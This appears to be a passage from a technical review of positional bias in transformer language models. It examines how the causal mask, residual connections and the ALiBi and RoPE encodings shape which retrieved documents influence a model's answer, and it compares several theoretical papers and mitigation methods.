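Averaging over heads can also hide the attention that affects the answer. Vicuna-7B has 1,024 heads, and perhaps only a few of them copy the answer. For example, ten heads might copy it, each giving 60% of its attention to the gold document in tenth place and 5% to document 1. The other 1,014 heads might have no effect on the answer and give 6% to document 1 and 3% to the gold document. The average would then be 6.0% for document 1 and 3.6% for the gold document. The curve would show a strong preference for document 1, although the heads that copy the answer give the gold document twelve times as much attention.

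A flat average could also hide a few strongly biased heads. Averages can mislead partly because attention weights sum to 1 in every head, so a head with almost no output counts as much as one with a large output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone correct for this in a second version of their measure, which compares each value vector with the combined output of all the heads in the layer.

### Influence on the prediction itself

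Other methods estimate how much each part of the input changes the model's prediction, without using attention weights. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh used gradients, which measure how strongly an output responds to small changes in an input, in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026). They gradually turned a blank input into the real text and calculated how much of the change in the prediction passed through the hidden state at each position in each layer.

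The texts were ordinary prose cut into overlapping windows of ten words. Each window started one word after the previous one, so every word included in the analysis appeared once in each of the ten positions. Differences between positions therefore could not come from the words. The pattern across positions was almost identical for eight texts and a scrambled version of one of them, with correlations above 0.99.

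If position made no difference, the first two words would have 20% of the influence, and so would the last two. In the early layers of the four models, the last two had about 30 to 40%. The first two had more than 25% in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, but much less in Phi-2. So some of the models show a U-shaped curve on this measure too, with more weight at the end than at the beginning. The dip in the middle was deeper with 50-word windows.

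Rahimi and colleagues also report that recency grows steadily with depth until the last token has nearly all the influence in the final layer. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because whatever the model uses has to reach the last token's hidden state by the final layer. If information from the first token moves to the last position in layer 10, the method attributes it to the last position from then on. The early layers, where the hidden states still mostly represent their own tokens, are a better guide to which parts of the text the model uses.

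None of this involved retrieved documents or questions, and a ten-word window is far shorter than a passage. The closest evidence for whole documents comes from Yang and colleagues and from *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, which disagree on whether the first document keeps its advantage after shuffling. Neither found the U-shaped curve that is common in attention weights.

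A more direct test of whether attention causes the bias is to change the attention weights without moving the documents, as Hsieh and colleagues did when they subtracted the positional part of the weights.

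## Why would a causal transformer favour early passages?

The causal mask lets information pass only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an early passage has more ways to influence the answer than a late one. In the Nobel prompt, information from document 1 can reach the final token directly or through any of the documents after it. Only the question comes after document 5, so information from that document has fewer indirect routes.

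### Counting the routes

At each layer, information either stays where it is or moves to a later token. In a model with T layers, the number of routes from token j to token i is

C(T − 1 + i − j, i − j)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two layers, information can get from token 1 to token 4 in four ways. It can wait at token 1 for a layer, stop over at token 2 or token 3, or go straight to token 4 and stay there. Token 2 has three routes to token 4, token 3 has two, and token 4 has one to itself. In a 32-layer model the four counts are 5,984, 528, 32 and 1.

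The share of information that passes along a route is the product of the attention weights on it. Adding up these products over all routes from an input token to the final state gives attention rollout, an estimate of how much that token contributes to the final state. Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers gives the same result.

Suppose attention is uniform, so that token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives half its attention to each of the first two tokens, and token 4 gives a quarter to each of the four. After two layers, the influence of token 1 on token 4 is

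(1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.521

Token 4 influences itself only through the route that stays in place, which carries 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.063. Token 1 has more than eight times the influence of token 4, although each token gives equal weight to every token it can attend to.

Residual connections change this, because they carry each token's old state forward. The table shows the influence on token 4 when attention supplies all of each new hidden state, and when it supplies half and the old state supplies the other half:

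| Layers | Source of the new state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | Attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 10 | Attention only | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Half attention, half old state | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 10 | Half attention, half old state | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

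With two layers and residual connections, the influence is U-shaped. Before the first layer, token 4's representation contains only its own information. Each round of attention replaces part of that with information from earlier tokens, and nothing shifts influence back towards later tokens. The residual connections slow this shift, so token 4 still has high influence after two layers but almost none after ten.

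### What happens as the layers multiply

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that as layers are added, the first token's share of the influence on every token approaches 100%, regardless of the text. Their Theorem 4.1 covers a network with a causal mask, one attention head per layer, and no positional encoding or residual connections. It also assumes that the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, stay bounded in size at every depth.

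These bounds keep the attention logits within a fixed range, so softmax never gives a permitted token a weight below some small positive number ε. Now trace the content of the final token back through the layers. At each step, at least a share ε of it leads to token 1. From there the trail can go nowhere else, because token 1 can attend only to itself. For any later token j, the theorem gives

influence of token j ≤ c × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

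where t is the number of layers after the first and c is a constant below 1. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as t grows. Wu and colleagues proved a similar result for models in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. In a long prompt, the first token then reaches the last one entirely through intermediaries.

The theorem concerns the first token, which in a RAG prompt usually belongs to the instructions. In the limit, document 1 would lose its influence like every other document, so any advantage it has must arise before the collapse is complete. The collapse can also be slow. In a 2,000-token prompt, ε is at most 1/2,000, and even at that value token 2 could still have 98% of the influence after 32 layers under the formula.

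To test the effect of depth, Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks on an artificial task. Each input listed eight labelled items, followed by another item of a type already listed, and the network had to give its label. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions, so the training data did not favour any position. The test used new item types, which the network could not have memorized. It placed identical items in two positions and compared accuracy when the correct label went with the earlier one with accuracy when it went with the later one.

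The networks favoured the earlier place, and this preference grew with the number of layers. This held with no positional encoding, with RoPE and with a distance penalty like ALiBi's, although the last two weakened the preference. The gap between the middle and last places was much smaller than the gap between the first place and either of them. That fits the route counts, since influence falls steeply near the start and then levels off.

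This is good evidence that a causal network can acquire a preference for early positions without learning it from biased data. However, the task had only eight items, and the networks were far smaller than a language model. When the training data favoured both ends, a two-layer network developed a U-shaped bias, so the data can matter as well.

### How residual connections prevent the collapse

Pretrained models do not depend on their first token alone. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the difference to the residual connections that the theorem leaves out. They represent each layer by a transition matrix:

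R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Here A is the matrix of attention weights, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves each token's state unchanged. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the new state that comes from attention. It was 1 in the attention-only rows of the table and 0.5 in the others. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives a rollout that includes the residual path, and the last row of the product shows how much each token influences the final one.

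Herasimchyk and colleagues prove two results for models with a limited number of layers. Both assume that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later positions. Specifically, a later token must never give a larger share of its attention to the first k positions than an earlier token does. The averaged attention of the models they studied almost satisfies this assumption, violating it in about 0.42% of comparisons for RoPE models and far fewer for ALiBi models.

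- **Primacy from the mask:** each added layer raises the share of influence held by the first k tokens or leaves it unchanged, for every k.
- **Recency from the residual path:** lowering λ in any layer reduces that share or leaves it unchanged, so influence stays closer to the end.

A third result covers positional encodings that favour nearby tokens, which also shift influence towards the end.

With unlimited layers, the outcome depends on the sum of the λ values across layers. If the sum is finite, each token keeps some influence over its own final state. If it is infinite, everything collapses onto the first token, as in the earlier theorem. Residual connections alone are therefore not enough to prevent the collapse, because the sum is infinite whenever λ is fixed at any value above zero.

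A real model has a limited number of layers, so its sum is always finite, and the distribution of influence depends on how large that sum is. In the four-token example, ten layers with λ = 0.5 give a total of 5 and leave token 4 with 0.9% of the influence. With 32 layers and λ = 0.05, the total is only 1.6, and the four tokens have 38.5%, 19.0%, 13.1% and 29.4% of the influence. This distribution is U-shaped again, despite the greater depth.

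Even so, the assumptions do not guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example in which the last token directs 98% of its attention to the middle one, and the middle one directs 99% to itself. With a total mixing of 2 in a continuous version of the model, 84% of the influence comes from the middle token. Strong enough attention to one passage can therefore outweigh the causal mask's bias toward early passages.

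### Comparing the prediction with trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory on ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, or 30 combinations. They estimated λ separately for each layer from the sizes of the hidden states:

λ = (size of new state + size of attention output − size of old state) / (2 × size of new state)

They then compared the predicted influence of each position with a measurement based on the gradients of the predicted next token's probability.

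Their score is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance that influence would have to move along the text to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Averaged over the 30 combinations, it was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with λ fixed at 0.5 and 0.09 with the estimated λ. The prediction also came close to a second measurement, made by setting one token's input vector to zero at a time and recording the change in the model's output. The average distance from that measurement was 0.10, and the two measurements differed by 0.06.

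The texts in the main test were only 256 tokens long. At 2,048 tokens, the estimated λ still did best in all ten models, but the margin over the fixed value was sometimes slight. For BLOOM-7B1 the distances were 0.14 and 0.15, and for MPT-7B 0.16 and 0.18.

The match is evidence of different things in ALiBi and RoPE models. For the ALiBi models, the researchers removed all content from the attention logits, so the prediction used only the mask, the fixed distance penalty and λ. Its success suggests that these three account for much of the average profile. Removing the content from a RoPE model would also remove its positional signal, so the researchers instead used the trained model's average attention patterns, adjusted for the value vectors. The RoPE predictions therefore include any positional bias the model learned in training.

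The researchers tested this more directly by multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models, leaving the residual path unchanged. Weaker attention should reduce the influence of the first 26 tokens and increase that of the last 26, and stronger attention should do the opposite. All 24 average changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to rule out chance. In BLOOM-7B1, weakening attention lowered the first 26 tokens' share of total influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.21. The balance between attention and the residual path affects which positions matter, but in that model a 20% change moved less than 1% of the total influence.

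### The U-shape before training

The λ values came from trained models, so training could still have produced the pattern. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) avoids this problem by studying networks with random weights. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so their products are close to zero and softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the permitted tokens. The uniform attention in the four-token example therefore roughly describes an untrained model.

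For long prompts, Chowdhury derives an exact formula. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the density of influence at x is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer this equals 1 everywhere, so position makes no difference. With two or more layers it rises without limit towards the start of the prompt and falls to zero at the end. With residual connections it becomes

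ρ(x) = (1 − α)^H δ(1 − x) + Σ C(H, r) α^r (1 − α)^(H−r) (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!

summed over r from 1 to H. The share α plays the same part as λ but is equal in all layers, and r counts the layers in which a route passes through attention instead of the residual path. The symbol δ(1 − x) stands for a spike at the very last token, which comes from the one route that uses the residual path throughout.

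Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The measurement again used gradients, this time those of the final hidden state. The rank correlation between formula and measurement was 0.99, and the Wasserstein distance was 0.02. The distance is more informative, because any two curves that fall steadily and then jump at the end will have a rank correlation close to 1.

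The U-shape remained after pretraining, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence, averaged over 200 texts, rose from about 100 in the untrained model to about 1,000 in the pretrained one. Training also added features that the formula does not contain. The peak at the end widened from a single token to the last 10 to 15% of the text. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without any separator, sharp spikes appeared where the excerpts met, but only in the trained model. Yi and colleagues likewise found that attention depends on where documents begin and end.

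Chowdhury describes the middle of the prompt as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks in proportion to 1/(H − 1)!, where H is the number of layers, but that factor comes from the formula without residual connections. For a 24-layer model, that formula gives a density of about 10⁻²⁶ halfway through the prompt. The full formula, which includes residual connections, gives about 10⁻⁴ with α = 0.5, so the middle is still at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the factorial suggests.

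### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts attribute primacy to the mask and at least part of recency to residual connections. They differ on how much of the U-shape in a trained model comes from the architecture.

Chowdhury calls Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument "partially circular" because it uses measurements from trained models to support a claim about architecture. The objection is strongest for the RoPE models, where the attention patterns also came from training, and weaker for the ALiBi models, where only λ was measured after training.

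Herasimchyk and colleagues respond that uniform attention with the same mixing in every layer is a special case of their model. This special case produces a falling curve with a spike on the final token, whereas the trained models they measured have broad peaks at both ends. Their fixed-mixing test does not settle the matter, because it set λ to 0.5 in every model, while Chowdhury treats α as a parameter to be fitted.

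The accounts also differ on positional encoding. Chowdhury argues that changing RoPE only treats a symptom, because removing it from the untrained Qwen2-0.5B left the curve almost unchanged. Random weights would produce this result anyway, since rotating random vectors gives vectors that are just as random. The test therefore does not show what RoPE does once training has given queries and keys some structure. In the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues, a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens adds to recency bias.

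The two sets of results are compatible if the early preference exists from the start and training widens the peak at the end. Neither study followed a model through full pretraining to check this. Chowdhury tracked a model for its first 100 training steps, during which spikes appeared and the middle fell further behind the end.

### The last token is not the last document

In the uniform model, the late peak falls on the final token of the prompt. In a RAG prompt, that token is part of the question or of the formatting after it, so the peak does not favour the last document.

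Take five documents of equal length, followed by a question so short that its length can be ignored. With two layers and α = 0.5, Chowdhury's formula divides the influence on the final state as follows:

| Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 | Document 5 | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.0% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 25.0% |

Influence is U-shaped over tokens but falls from each document to the next, and the last document has less than half the influence of the first. More layers or a different α would change the percentages but not their order, because the curve always falls apart from the spike. The mask and residual connections of an untrained model can therefore explain why a model favours document 1, but not why it would favour document 5 over document 3.

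A trained model's late peak is wider. It covers the last 10 to 15% of a 2,048-token prompt, or about 200 to 300 tokens, which is enough for a short question and one or two passages of 100 tokens each. If the last document gains from this, part of the cause must be something added by training, such as the way the model uses its positional encoding.

### From influence to answers

Even an accurate influence profile does not predict how often a model answers correctly. A gradient measures the effect of small changes to document 1, and those changes might slightly alter the probability of "Röntgen" in every prompt without ever making "Goeppert Mayer" the more likely answer. Chowdhury says that the measure does not capture retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. Neither study measured influence on prompts that ended with a question about one of several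 documents.

Accuracy tests can check some of the theory's predictions. In the uniform model, a token's influence depends on its relative position, so the first tenth of a prompt should have the same influence when the prompt is twice as long. Veseli and colleagues found instead that primacy dropped steeply once the input filled more than about half of the context window, which path counting does not explain.

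The evidence on depth is mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question. Qwen1.5-4B was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second, so it strongly favoured the second answer. Qwen1.5-110B was right 87.2% and 75.7% of the time respectively, so it favoured the first. Larger models usually have more layers, so this shift towards the first answer fits the theory, although they also differ in many other ways. The trend went the other way when Liu, Gu and colleagues tested models with retrieved passages. The 32-billion-parameter vision-language version of Qwen2.5 lost only 10.5 points between first and last place, less than any of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even though Qwen2.5 has 64 layers at 32 billion parameters and 28 at 7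 billion.

### Removing the causal order between documents

If the mask favours early documents, letting the documents attend to one another in both directions should remove the advantage. Wang and colleagues did this in trained models, without further training, using a method they call PINE. It makes two changes in every layer and head:

1. **Attention between documents:** tokens in document 1 can attend to document 5 as well as the reverse. Within a document, the causal mask stays in place, so the model can still follow the order of the words.
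2. **Positions of documents:** the method ignores the order in the prompt. For each document, it first computes attention to the others without positional encoding, then assigns the most relevant ones the closest positions. It does the same for the tokens that come after the documents.

Together, the two changes make the output independent of document order by construction, so accuracy under the full method must be the same wherever the relevant document appears. This result therefore cannot show whether the mask or the positional encoding caused the bias.

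Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the *Lost in the Middle* questions with only the first change, which removes the causal order between documents but keeps their original positions. The difference in accuracy between the ordinary model and this version generally shrank as the gold document moved later, and the modified version tended to be more accurate when the gold document came late. This is the pattern to expect if the mask had been helping early documents while RoPE helped late ones. The paper plots these results but gives no numbers for each position, so the size of the mask's contribution remains unclear.

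Removing the bias did not make the model more accurate overall. Full PINE scored 1.2 points higher than the ordinary model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. It avoided the ordinary model's low scores at the worst positions but also lost its high scores at the best ones. Compared with changing the mask alone, reassigning positions as well added 0.3 points with 10 documents and 1.5 with 20. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method estimates relevance less accurately when there are many documents. The model had also not been trained with attention in both directions, which could lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to position.

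Another of their comparisons cut all attention between the passages. Information from the first passage could then no longer reach the output by way of the second, so path counting predicts a weaker preference for the first. Wang and colleagues used this as a baseline in the test with two answers, and their scores, in per cent correct, allow a check:

| Model | Attention between the answers | Better answer first | Better answer second |
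|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Ordinary | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | None | 61.3 | 52.2 |

As predicted, Llama lost 11 points when the better answer came first and almost nothing when it came second. Qwen did the opposite, and its slight preference for the first answer grew to 9 points.

A possible reason is that the causal mask also gives late passages an advantage. In an ordinary model, the second answer's tokens can attend to the first answer, so their hidden states can already contain a comparison of the two, while the first answer's cannot. Cutting the attention between the answers removes both the first answer's extra routes to the end of the prompt and the second answer's access to the first. Which loss matters more may depend on how the model learned to compare answers. Path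 counting measures only how much of a passage reaches the end of the prompt, so it leaves out what a late passage gains from attending to earlier ones.

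## Does positional encoding explain the pull of late passages?

Positional encoding partly explains the pull of late passages in ALiBi models, but it is unclear how much it explains in RoPE models. ALiBi lowers the attention logits of distant tokens by design, so it favours the last passage, which is closest to the question. RoPE can favour near, distant or intermediate tokens, depending on the queries and keys the model has learned.

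### A fixed penalty for distance

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced ALiBi so that models trained on short texts could handle longer ones. It subtracts a penalty from each attention logit in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d − m(i − j)

Each head has its own slope m, which the designers set before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256.

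Take five documents of 100 tokens each, followed by a very short question. The middle of document 5 is about 50 tokens from the end of the prompt and the middle of document 1 about 450. If the tokens in both places have the same key, document 1's token loses an extra 400 × m from its logit:

| Slope of the head | Extra penalty on document 1's token | Attention to document 5's token, relative to document 1's |
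|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 1.56 | 4.8 times |
| 1/128 | 3.13 | 23 times |
| 1/64 | 6.25 | 518 times |
| 1/2 | 200 | about 10⁸⁷ times |

In the flattest head, a relevant token in document 1 can still receive more attention than a late token if its content gives it a logit more than 1.56 higher. In the steepest head, no realistic difference in content would be enough. Adding heads adds slopes between these values, but the flattest stays at 1/256. Press and colleagues describe ALiBi as having an "inductive bias towards recency".

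### Rotation by position

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed speed θ, which differs from pair to pair. The query turns by iθ and the key by jθ, so the angle between them changes by (i − j)θ, which depends only on their distance. The logit becomes

s(i, j) = (1/√d) × Σ |q_n| |k_n| cos(φ_n − (i − j)θ_n), summed over the pairs n

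where |q_n| and |k_n| are the lengths of the two arrows and φ_n is the angle between them before rotation. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

A cosine is largest when the angle is zero. If the query and key are aligned before rotation, distance can only lower the score at first, but rotation can raise the score if they start out misaligned. The table shows this for the same five documents as before, using a single pair of dimensions that rotates at 0.002 radians per token and is scaled so that its maximum contribution to the logit is 1.

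| Angle before rotation | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 | Document 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 radians | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 radians | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The same encoding favours the last document in the top row, the middle one in the second row and the first in the third. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved more generally, in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest attention weight at exactly that distance.

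Small trained networks show the same contrast. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), the task was to pick out the token a fixed number of places back. Networks with ALiBi succeeded when the target was one place back but failed when it was two, while networks with RoPE succeeded in both cases. ALiBi's penalty only grows with distance, so it cannot single out the second-nearest token.

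### The dispute over decay in RoPE

Many papers nevertheless describe RoPE as weakening attention over distance. The claim goes back to Jianlin Su and colleagues, who introduced the method. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) gives their result as a limit on the size of the score at distance r:

|score at distance r| ≤ C × (|S₁(r)| + |S₂(r)| + … )

Here C depends on the query and key, and Sₙ(r) is the sum of n arrows of length 1, the first turned by θ₁r, the second by θ₂r and so on. At distance zero, all the arrows point the same way, so the sums are as large as possible. At larger distances, the arrows point in different directions and partly cancel.

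The formula is only an upper bound, as *CoPE* (2026) correctly describes it, so a score can rise with distance while staying below it. The formula therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *Beyond Sequential Distance* that attention must decay. The bound also applies to the absolute value of the score, so when it drops low enough, it forces large negative scores up towards zero, which would give irrelevant tokens more attention.

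Barbero and colleagues object that the usual demonstrations of decay assume constant queries and keys, such as vectors of all ones. These line up perfectly before rotation, as in the top row of the table. When they instead drew queries and keys independently from a normal distribution, the average score was zero at every distance, so there was no decay.

Random vectors are not realistic either. Training aligns the keys of relevant tokens with the queries that should attend to them, so the aligned case may be closer to the truth for a gold document. The objection shows that RoPE does not have to favour nearby tokens, but a trained model's queries and keys could still make it do so.

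Barbero and colleagues also examined a trained model, Google's Gemma 7B. They measured the average length of each pair in its queries and keys, which limits how much that pair can affect the logit. The slowest pairs were by far the longest in every layer. The model used the fastest pairs mainly in the first and last layers, where some heads attended to the current or previous token whatever it was. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. If most content matching relies on slow pairs, it should change little over the few hundred tokens between documents.

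Later work compares the scores of two tokens instead of looking at the score of one. According to *CoPE*, a model's ability to attend more to similar tokens than to random ones fades with distance, mainly because of the slow pairs. The model would then be less able to pick out a gold document at the start of the prompt, even if its total attention to that part of the prompt stayed the same. *Beyond Real* (2025) argues instead that similar tokens keep a high score on average at any distance.

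The most recent contribution, by Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, drops the assumptions about how queries and keys are distributed. For one query and two competing keys, it tracks the difference between their scores:

D(r) = s₊(r) − s₋(r)

The key s₊ has the higher score at distance zero, so wherever D(r) is negative, distance alone has reversed which key scores higher. The main risk comes from the fast pairs, whose combined contribution over a long window behaves like random noise with an average near zero. The larger this contribution is, the more often reversals are likely to occur. The slow pairs hardly change. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair in Llama 3 makes more than 5,215 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one.

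In rotary position encoding, a steady preference for the last document would have to come mostly from pairs of dimensions that rotate at intermediate speed, which turn noticeably over the length of a prompt but not many times. Faster pairs add noise that does not favour one end of the prompt, because a reversal can appear and vanish within a few tokens. The slowest pairs barely move, so they do not favour one end either.

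### Decay against depth

Even where decay exists, it competes with the growing number of indirect routes from early tokens. Wu and colleagues, whose theorem on the causal mask appears in the previous section, worked out the balance for both encodings. For ALiBi, their Theorem 4.5 gives the influence of a token at distance x, up to constant factors, as

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx)

where t is the number of layers after the first. The first factor counts the routes and grows with distance, while the second is the penalty. Their product peaks at

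x = t / (e^m − 1)

With t = 32, the most influential distance is about 304 tokens at m = 0.1 and about 19 at m = 1. In the five-document prompt, 304 tokens back is near the border between documents 2 and 3, and 19 tokens back is in document 5. With ALiBi's flattest slope of 1/256, the peak would be more than 8,000 tokens away, so in a shorter prompt influence would keep rising back to the first token. Adding layers also moves the peak further back, so a deep network can favour early tokens even when the penalty favours nearby ones in every layer.

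The formula has only one peak, so it cannot produce a U-shaped curve. It also assumes one head per layer with the same slope throughout, and it leaves out residual connections, which add a bias towards late positions. A real ALiBi model combines heads with steep slopes, which bias attention towards the end, and heads with shallow slopes, which leave the mask's bias towards early positions almost intact. Together they could produce a peak at each end.

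For RoPE, Theorem 4.7 replaces the penalty with a much gentler one:

C(t + x, x) × e^(−c x² θ²)

Here θ is the speed of the slowest pair and c is an unknown constant. The theorem assumes that the model uses only this pair, that queries and keys almost line up before rotation, and that the pair turns by no more than half a circle over the whole prompt. Barbero and colleagues dispute the second assumption, so the theorem cannot settle their objection. Wu and colleagues also prove a version for several pairs, but it applies the half-circle limit to the fastest pair too. That pair turns one radian per token, so a prompt could have at most four tokens. The result therefore applies only to models that effectively ignore their fast pairs.

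With θ = 1/10,000 and c set to 1 for illustration, a distance of 2,000 tokens lowers the weight by only about 4%. In the example, the weights at the middle of document 5 and the middle of document 1 differ by 0.2%. A larger c would make the decay stronger. If the slow pair contributed 10 to the logit of a perfectly aligned token, 2,000 tokens of distance would lower the logit by about 0.2, reducing the token's weight by 18% relative to an identical token nearby.

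Passing information through intermediate tokens reduces the loss further. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance, crossing 2,000 tokens in 32 equal steps incurs 1/32 of the total penalty of crossing them in one. ALiBi's penalty grows linearly with distance, so dividing the distance into steps doesn't change the total.

The slowest pair therefore poorly explains a clear preference for the last document. A pair ten times as fast would have an exponent a hundred times as large, and 2,000 tokens would then lower the weight by 98%. How strongly RoPE favours late documents in a given model depends on how much the model relies on such pairs and how well its queries and keys line up in them, and neither theorem covers these factors.

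In Wu and colleagues' small networks, the ALiBi-style penalty weakened the preference for early items considerably more than RoPE did. But the penalty's slope was 0.8, steeper than any of ALiBi's eight standard slopes.

### Compressing the distances

If decay makes a model neglect distant documents, making them appear closer should help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in another paper called *Found in the Middle*. Their method, Ms-PoE, requires no further training. It divides RoPE's position numbers by a ratio between 1.2 and 1.8, so a token 1,000 places away is rotated as if it were 556 to 833 places away.

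The method sets each head's ratio by counting how many tokens receive more than three times the average attention from the last token of the prompt. Heads with many such tokens tend to find the relevant document wherever it is, so they get ratios near 1.2. Heads with few tend to attend to the beginning and end of the prompt, and get ratios near 1.8.

The main test used Vicuna-7B, a RoPE model, with ten documents and 500 questions for each position of the gold document. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

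| Position numbers | Gold 1st | Gold 3rd | Gold 5th | Gold 7th | Gold 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 64.8 |
| Divided by 1.5 in every head | 65.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
| Ms-PoE | 65.6 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 67.2 |

Ms-PoE raised accuracy most when the answer was in the seventh document, by 6.8 points, and least when it was in the first, by 1.6. If the gains came from reducing the decay of attention with distance, the first document should have gained the most, because it is furthest from the question and its distance shrinks the most. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points when the answer was in the last document, although that document's distance could shrink only a little.

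The choice of heads also mattered more than the compression itself. Average accuracy over the first, middle and last places was 62.1% for the unchanged model, 61.7% when the researchers assigned the same ratios to heads at random, and 65.3% when they assigned them by their method. They chose the range from 1.2 to 1.8 because it did best on this same test, so the gains may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

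Using one ratio for all heads gives a simpler test of decay:

| Ratio | Gold at the beginning | Gold in the middle | Gold at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (distances doubled) | 56.0 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| 2.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.0 |

Doubling the distances gave the end an advantage of 12 points over the beginning, compared with less than one point in the unchanged model. This is the best evidence here that RoPE can push a trained model towards late documents. Compressing the distances did not correspondingly help the beginning. At a ratio of 2.5, the beginning lost 4.5 points and the end lost 7.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to position numbers that the model never saw in training, such as fractions. The same problem complicates the result for doubled distances, since the model had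 not learned to read text with every other position number missing.

### Training with a different encoding or none

Changing the encoding before training avoids the problem of unfamiliar positions. Barbero and colleagues trained several versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from scratch and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 4.86 with no positional encoding and 4.46 with ordinary RoPE. Leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated gave 4.44, so any slight decay those pairs produce did not help the model. But perplexity does not show which documents a model would favour.

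Wu and colleagues measured that preference directly in small two-layer networks. They used training data in which the matching item was equally likely to be in the first or the last position. A network with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the first position. Networks with RoPE, or with an older encoding that adds a position signal to each token, learned to favour both ends. When the training data favoured the middle, networks with either encoding learned to favour the middle too.

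In these networks, the encoding made a preference for late items possible, and the training data determined whether the network acquired it. This also fits Chowdhury's finding that removing RoPE from an untrained model changes almost nothing. If the same is true of language models, RoPE lets a model tell which document is last, and training teaches it to rely on that document. But the evidence comes from lists of eight items, and Wu and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what positional bias natural text contains.

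The newest results come from adjusting RoPE in trained models. Wu, Du and Peng changed the strength of the fast pairs and raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the best results from 49 combinations of task and setting. They confirm that RoPE can greatly affect long-context accuracy, but a higher score on a whole task does not show whether the last document lost any advantage.

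### Why decay fails for document 1

When the question is at the end of the prompt, document 1 is always the furthest from it. If attention simply decayed with distance, accuracy would be lowest when the gold document came first and would rise steadily as it moved towards last place.

With its positions unchanged, Vicuna-7B, by contrast, scored 6.6 points higher when the gold document was first than when it was fifth. The gap was much larger when Zhang and colleagues gave the model 50 pairs of identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. It answered correctly 92% of the time when the pair containing that identifier came first, 8% when it came thirtieth and 30% when it came last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from a model family that uses RoPE, reverses the predicted order when the distractors are hard.

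Decay fails most clearly as an explanation in ALiBi models, where it is certain to be present. MPT-30B-Instruct did slightly better on the *Lost in the Middle* questions when the gold document was first of twenty than when it was tenth, although decay favors the later position. In Falcon-RW-7B, another ALiBi model, Herasimchyk and colleagues found that the earliest tokens influenced the prediction more than those in the middle, even though every head penalizes the earliest tokens more heavily.

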